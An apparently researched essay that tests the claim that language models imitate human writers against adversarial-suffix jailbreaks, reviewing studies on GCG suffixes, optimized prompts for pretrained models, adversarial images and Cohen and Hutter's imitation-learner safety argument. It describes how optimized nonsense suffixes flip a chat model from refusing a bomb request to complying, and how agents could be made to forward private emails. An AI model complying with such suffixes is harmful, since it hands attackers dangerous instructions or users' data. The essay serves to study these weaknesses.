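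If the correct model is among those the learner considers, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action by itself, so it has zero probability of choosing an action that the demonstrator would never take. The correct model remains among them throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α ÷ *w*, where *w* is the learner's initial weight on that model and α is a setting that determines how many models the learner considers. If *w* is one in a thousand and α is one in a hundred thousand, that probability is at least 99%.

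The learner also asks less and less often. In a simulation, it imitated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it asked the agent an average of about 490 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The formal result that unlikely events stay unlikely is much weaker than this simulation suggests. With the values of α and *w* above and 1,000 decisions between two actions, the published bound is informative only for events whose probability is below about 10^-158,000,000 when the demonstrator is acting. Cohen and Hutter call the bound's dependence on these values a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They also assume that the learner's initial set of models includes the correct model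 of the demonstrator, which they concede is often unrealistic for human demonstrators.

An ordinary language model has no equivalent of the last column. Its next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so it produces something however unfamiliar the context is. A chat model can write that it doesn't understand, but that reply is also a predicted continuation, and an unfamiliar context can make it less probable. Developers also usually finish training a model before they release it. Cohen and Hutter point out that this assumes the model won't later face very different situations.

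Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers who apply a KL penalty base it on the cautious learner instead of the pretrained model. They prove that this penalty restrains a chat model at least as strongly as one based on the human demonstrators, as long as the learner keeps the correct model under consideration. But the exact learner needs too much computation to run, and nobody has found a practical approximation. As of 2025, Cohen and colleagues knew of no leading language model whose training reflected the idea.

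## Whether the suffixes refute the human-imitator claim

A clerk who answers letters for a public library receives one asking how to build a bomb and declines to help. The next day the same letter arrives with about twenty fragments of words, punctuation and code added after the last line. The clerk might suspect a printer fault, ignore the extra characters or ask what they mean, but would almost certainly still decline. A chat model that receives the same two messages may refuse the first and answer the second.

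This difference suggests an argument against the human-imitator claim:

1. The model complies because of the suffix.
2. No human writer would change a refusal into an answer because of it.
3. A faithful imitator of human writers would not do so either.
4. Therefore, the model is not a faithful imitator on all inputs.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the four steps are a reconstruction. One closely related argument, from the forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, is that a system can predict human text well without thinking as people do. The post gives the example of a person who works out in their head what a short computer program will print and a computer that runs the program, which both get the right answer by very different processes. That argument is about what happens inside the model and would hold even if everything the model wrote looked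 human, whereas the suffix argument is about the model's behavior.

Vision researchers have discussed an even closer version. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, such images have cast doubt on whether machine vision resembles human vision at all.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, because one exception refutes a claim about all inputs. But each premise can be disputed, and some people may accept the conclusion while denying that it matters.

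### Whether the suffix only removes refusal training

The suffix clearly causes the model to comply, in the ordinary sense of "causes", since the model refuses the same request without it. A random string of the same length hardly weakened the internal signal of refusal in the small Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues studied.

An objector can accept this and still argue that the model is imitating someone. Developers first train a model to predict human text and only later train it to refuse. Plenty of people on the internet would answer a request for dangerous instructions, so the pretrained model might have answered it too. In that case, the suffix only undoes the refusal training, and the model goes back to imitating those people. It would still be odd that nonsense can do this, but the answer would be what the model would have written before it was trained to refuse.

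This objection fits many models from 2023 and 2024. The pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma gave harmful answers to most of the requests that Qi and colleagues tried, and refusal training mainly changed how the chat versions began their answers.

It fits some newer models less well, because their developers begin addressing safety during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard pretrained model completed 44% of unsafe prompts, while a model pretrained with safety in mind completed 11%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three pretrained models on 200 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. Possible causes of these refusals include filtered training data and examples of safe behavior in the pretraining text.

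If a suffix made that Qwen model comply, it couldn't be restoring the model's pretrained behavior, because the pretrained model already refuses. A GCG search on such a model would therefore test the objection directly, but nobody seems to have published one.

The objection defends the human-imitator claim for pretrained models but gives it up for chat models, which are the ones most people use. Refusal training also relies on human examples and judgments, so a defender can't easily say that a chat model's refusals have nothing to do with imitating people.

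Cases where the model has nothing to refuse also help answer the objection. Nonsense prompts can make chat models write chosen harmless sentences, sometimes better than readable prompts can. In *Talking Nonsense*, Llama-2-7B gave the tokens of a target Wikipedia sentence an average probability of about 55% after a nonsense prompt and 15% after a natural one. On Vicuna-7B the natural prompts did better, with 91% against 77%. These percentages are geometric averages calculated from the reported losses. Removing a refusal can't explain why nonsense would make a harmless sentence, such as one about a footballer, more probable.

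Those were still chat models, so the best evidence comes from searches on models that had only been pretrained and had no refusal training to undo. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a short trigger that made GPT-2 more likely to produce such statements. With the trigger in front, GPT-2 wrote racist text even when the user's words were neutral. But the trigger included the name of a racial group, and a person who had to continue it might also have expected something hateful. The result shows that optimized text can steer a pretrained model, but not that the model's response was especially inhuman.

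Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how far this steering can go. They borrowed an idea from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs move a system toward a desired state. For a given passage, the reachable set contains every output that some prompt of limited length can produce:

reachable set = all outputs *y* for which some prompt of at most *k* tokens, placed before the passage, makes the model write *y*

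"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Llama-7B and two sizes of Falcon predict a chosen next word after a passage from Wikipedia. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen word was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 words the model had considered most likely. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely words the most likely. The true rates may be higher, since a search can miss prompts that exist.

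Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a prompt may still be able to produce an output with a low likelihood. This matters for the human-imitator claim because a very low probability can be mistaken for a sign that a model won't do something. However, the study tested only a single next word, and its definition of a reachable output allows the prompt to contain that word. A person can also be led to say an unlikely word by someone who has just mentioned it.

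Rakotonirina and colleagues set a harder task for Pythia, which is also purely pretrained, by searching for prompts that produce whole continuations. They discarded any continuation that closely resembled the article's real text, so the search wasn't just retrieving memorized passages. Most pairs of neighboring tokens in the resulting prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in ordinary text. Pythia was therefore continuing the prompt's last token in a normal way, even though most of the prompt was unlike its training data.

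We can't tell how far this departs from human behavior, because we don't know how people would typically continue a jumble that ends in "where." The program always took the model's most probable next token, so even an exact continuation may have had a low probability. Because Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only the prompts that worked, their results don't show how often such a search succeeds.

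The sensitivity appears in more than one family of models. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* covers 17 open models, both pretrained and chat versions, as well as a small model trained only on simple children's stories. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass," the search on the small model returned unrelated words, including "Bananas," "goat" and "Jazz." Where the researchers could check the training data, the optimized prompts relied more on rare tokens than natural prompts did. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few of the model's activations, even though the prompts led to similar outputs. The models therefore don't simply process the gibberish as if it were the original sentence.

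If models without refusal training are also sensitive in this way, refusal training can't be the source of the sensitivity. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise, although the exact case in the clerk example, where nonsense turns a refusal into an answer, still has not been clearly demonstrated in a pretrained model.

### Whether a person could fall for a suffix

The clerk would surely not give in to twenty fragments of nonsense. When the nonsense doesn't work, chat models often respond as the clerk would. In two of the failed attempts printed in *Talking Nonsense*, Llama-2 was given such a prompt. In one it called the prompt a cryptic message and offered an interpretation, and in the other it took the prompt for code meant to put an image in an email. A puzzled person might well write either reply. Only the strings that the search had successfully tuned produced a different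 kind of reply.

But the comparison may be unfair to the model. A program tuned the suffix to that model, or to similar ones, by testing about 256,000 candidates. Nobody has done the same to the clerk. If each test took the clerk one minute, the search would last 178 days without a break, and the clerk would remember the earlier letters. A program also can't read a gradient from the clerk, who would answer yes or no rather than give an exact loss. Some string of twenty fragments might make this particular clerk comply, but we have no way to find it.

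Research on images makes this more plausible. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer instead of searching on a person, much as Zou and colleagues relied on it instead of searching on ChatGPT. Elsayed's team optimized images against computer vision models whose weights they knew, and adapted those models to match the first stage of human visual processing. When they showed the images to people for a limited time, the ones that transferred strongly between models also influenced how people classified them.

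Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that slight changes to images affect people, though far less than they affect neural networks. A network that correctly labels an elephant may confidently call it a clock after a subtle change, while a person might dismiss the change as a harmless flaw. They write that the networks' brittleness "may point to a fundamental difference" between human and machine perception.

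Researchers also disagree about whether people can see what the machine responds to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict a machine's labels for many kinds of adversarial images, including handwritten digits, photographs of objects and pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, finding that people's agreement with the machine was weak and varied widely between people and between images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as color, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Even people who can guess the machine's label might not make the same mistake themselves.

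The image studies show that optimized inputs can influence people's quick judgments of what a picture shows, but that is far from what happens to the model. A person who misread a request might answer the wrong question. The chat model doesn't seem to misread the request, since it often still represents the request as harmful while it complies. Meaningless inputs can also affect people powerfully, as when flashing lights cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but a seizure isn't a coherent answer to a harmful request. Nobody seems to have tested whether suffixes that work on many language models make people any more willing to comply.

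The premise can mean two things, and the objection affects only one of them:

- **No person would comply because of this particular string.** This is very plausible. Many researchers have read suffixes that work on several models, and none seems to have reported an effect on themselves. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* printed one for a general audience and remarked that it makes no sense to humans.
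- **No person would comply because of any string, even one optimized for them.** Nobody knows whether this is true, and the image studies give some reason to doubt it.

The argument requires only that this particular string would not work on the clerk, because an imitator has to respond to each input as people would. If a different string would work on the clerk, the clerk and the model would share a general weakness, but the model would still answer this letter in a way the clerk never would.

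The objection is a good answer to a different argument, that any system nonsense can control must have a mind quite unlike ours. People might share the weakness, but they have never faced an attacker who could test them hundreds of thousands of times to find it.

The human-imitator claim also refers to "some human writer," who need not be typical. Among billions of people, somebody might refuse the plain letter but answer the strange one as a joke, or because they had read about the attack and wanted to play along. This reply makes the claim hard to refute, because nearly any behavior might have someone willing to do it. It also doesn't explain how often the model complies. If one person in a million would play along, an accurate imitator should comply about once in a million attempts, but the suffix made for Vicuna worked on 98% of new requests.

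### What a faithful imitator should expect

A more serious difficulty is that some people would play along because they have read about the attack. A pretrained model imitates documents rather than clerks, and some documents now describe adversarial suffixes. Popular Science explained that a chatbot refuses a request for a bomb tutorial, then printed the same request with a suffix and reported that the chatbot described what to do. Research papers contain similar material. Developers collect training data from the web, where such text now appears, but it is unknown whether they trained any particular model on these pages.

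Suppose a training set contains 100 documents in which an unreadable string follows a harmful request. In 30 of them, the string got there by accident, and a refusal or a puzzled question comes next. The other 70 are articles and transcripts about the attack, and 50 of these show the chatbot complying. A predictor that matches these documents exactly would give compliance a probability of 50%. It would imitate the text perfectly and still behave quite unlike the library clerk.

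If a model complies because its training text correctly records chatbots complying when given such suffixes, then how human writers would respond does not show how a faithful imitator would. The human-imitator claim might not even apply, since it is about models trained on human text, and the transcripts include sentences that a chatbot wrote.

Future models could learn from published reports of these suffixes, but that can't explain the original results. The models that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023 were trained before anyone published the suffixes that worked on them, and so was GPT-2, which was attacked four years earlier.

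The explanation that models learned from articles that chatbots give in to gibberish also fits poorly with how selective the attack is. Such a model should respond to most strings that look like the ones in the articles. But random strings have little effect, and many of the suffixes that GCG produces work on few requests or none. Nonsense prompts optimized to produce an exact sentence usually failed after a change to one token, which a reader of news articles would hardly notice.

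Contamination could still add to the effect in newer models. To measure it, researchers could take published suffixes and new ones that work equally well on an old model, then compare them on models trained before and after publication. If the published suffixes gained an advantage over the new ones on the later models, the training text would be a likely cause. The published suffixes could also work less well on later models, because developers may have taught those models to refuse requests that contain them.

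Even without contamination, this premise depends on what "faithful" means. If it means accurate on average, a faithful imitator can still comply with the strange letter, because a string as improbable as a suffix adds almost nothing to a model's average error. If it means accurate for every possible input, the premise is true almost by definition, and the suffix shows that the model is not faithful in this sense. But a defender may reply that nobody should have expected a real system to be accurate for every input.

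Cohen and Hutter claim something between these two, that an "advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well." They could reply that the models of 2023 were not advanced enough. This would be a fair answer if better imitators reliably resisted the suffixes, and suffixes from small open models do seem to transfer poorly to the leading commercial models of 2025. However, those models may resist them because of refusal training or filters rather than better imitation. Without a measure of how advanced a learner has to be, Cohen and Hutter could explain away any failure in this way.

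### Two reasons to think the exception doesn't matter

The human-imitator claim is about how a model responds to a situation, so it can't be judged by the answer alone. A defender who accepts that the model isn't a faithful imitator on all inputs can still point out that a human could have written the answer. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes how the internet text that models learn from includes hateful comments, racist screeds and conspiracy theories along with useful information. When a chat model writes something harmful, it is usually close to what some person has already written. But suppose the clerk replied to every letter containing a semicolon with the same recipe for fish soup. A person could have written the recipe, but no person would answer letters that way. If a reply only had to be something a human could write, almost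 nothing that a model wrote in good English could count against the claim.

The defender can also say that such inputs hardly ever arise unless someone is looking for them, which is probably true. Working strings are rare among random ones, and many are so fragile that a small typing error would break them. So the claim that a model will act as no human would "at most very rarely" holds for ordinary conversations, but not for inputs that an attacker can choose, since one universal suffix can work on most of the harmful requests that people have tried with it. How often a model fails this way depends on who writes its inputs, which training doesn't determine. Agents that read emails and web pages, for example, receive text from strangers, including any who want to control them.

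### Which conclusions the suffixes support

People can draw three different conclusions from the clerk's two letters. The most modest is that the model's imitation of people is not exact everywhere. The evidence for this is very strong, even for someone who accepts every doubt about individual experiments. We would expect some errors from any system that learns from a limited amount of text, but these are large. The model goes from almost always refusing to usually complying, in response to a change that would not affect the clerk's decision.

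A stronger conclusion is that human likeness on ordinary text doesn't guarantee human likeness elsewhere. The suffixes support this well, because a model that answers normal requests much as a person would can behave quite differently when a strange suffix is added. Suffixes found on one model also often work on others, which makes it less likely that the effect is an accident of a single system.

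Other evidence doesn't depend on an attacker. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that training a model to predict internet text affects how it handles any task. They predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer, the input or the task was improbable, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks.

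| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy in the probable case | Accuracy in the improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher (likely or unlikely sentence as the answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely sentence as the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher (likely or unlikely sentence as the input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare version of the rules) | 42% | 23% |

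A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did well with the common shift and badly with the rare one. Once the library clerk understood the method, counting 12 places would be no harder than counting 13. The clerk might read familiar sentences a little faster than odd ones, since people also use expectations when they read, but would probably not fail on most of the odd ones.

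McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should not evaluate language models "as if they are humans." They used simple prompts, though, and they note that prompting a model to reason step by step can raise accuracy substantially. Newer models that reason before answering probably make fewer of these mistakes. The tests also compared easier cases with harder ones rather than measuring the best the models could do.

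Unlikely sentences and unusual ciphers are much closer to what real users send than the suffixes are, since an optimizer picked the suffixes as the worst cases from the extreme end of improbable text. The models also departed from what a person would do on these inputs, but they mostly made ordinary mistakes rather than reversing a decision. Human likeness therefore seems to weaken gradually as text becomes less familiar, and a search can find places where it fails completely.

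It is less clear what this shows about how a model works internally. If a model wrote like a person because it processed language the way a person does, its likeness to people should extend fairly well to unfamiliar text. The suffixes are some evidence against that. In the discussion below *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, one commenter listed many studies comparing language models with recordings of brain activity, as evidence that models and brains represent meaning in similar ways. The post's author replied that these studies show a likeness to the brain's language areas, not to human thinking as a whole. Both could be right, because a model might represent the words of the letter much as the clerk does and still lack whatever lets the clerk notice that twenty fragments of nonsense are no reason to change an answer.

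The suffixes don't support the most dramatic conclusion, that the model must be dangerous or superhuman. Complying with a request because of gibberish takes no special ability. The model may recognize fragments of more languages than any one reader knows, but it uses them to do something a human clerk would consider a mistake.

The attack can do harm, mostly through what the attacker asks for. When a suffix makes a chat model explain how to build a bomb, the danger depends on how good the explanation is and who reads it. When it makes an agent forward private emails, the danger depends on what the agent has access to. In both cases, a person chose the goal and a program searched for the suffix, so the model's compliance doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.

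The suffixes weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument that an advanced imitator would not cause human extinction. That argument is reassuring only if the imitation stays good in a situation no human has ever been in. The clerk's letters show that a model can imitate people well on familiar text and then make a large error on an input outside its training text. Good imitation in ordinary conversations is therefore weaker evidence about such a situation than it might seem.

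That alone doesn't justify expecting a catastrophe. An optimizer selected the suffix because it produced the error the attacker wanted. Nobody selects the errors a model makes in an unfamiliar situation, so most of them would probably look like confusion rather than the coordinated steps of a takeover.
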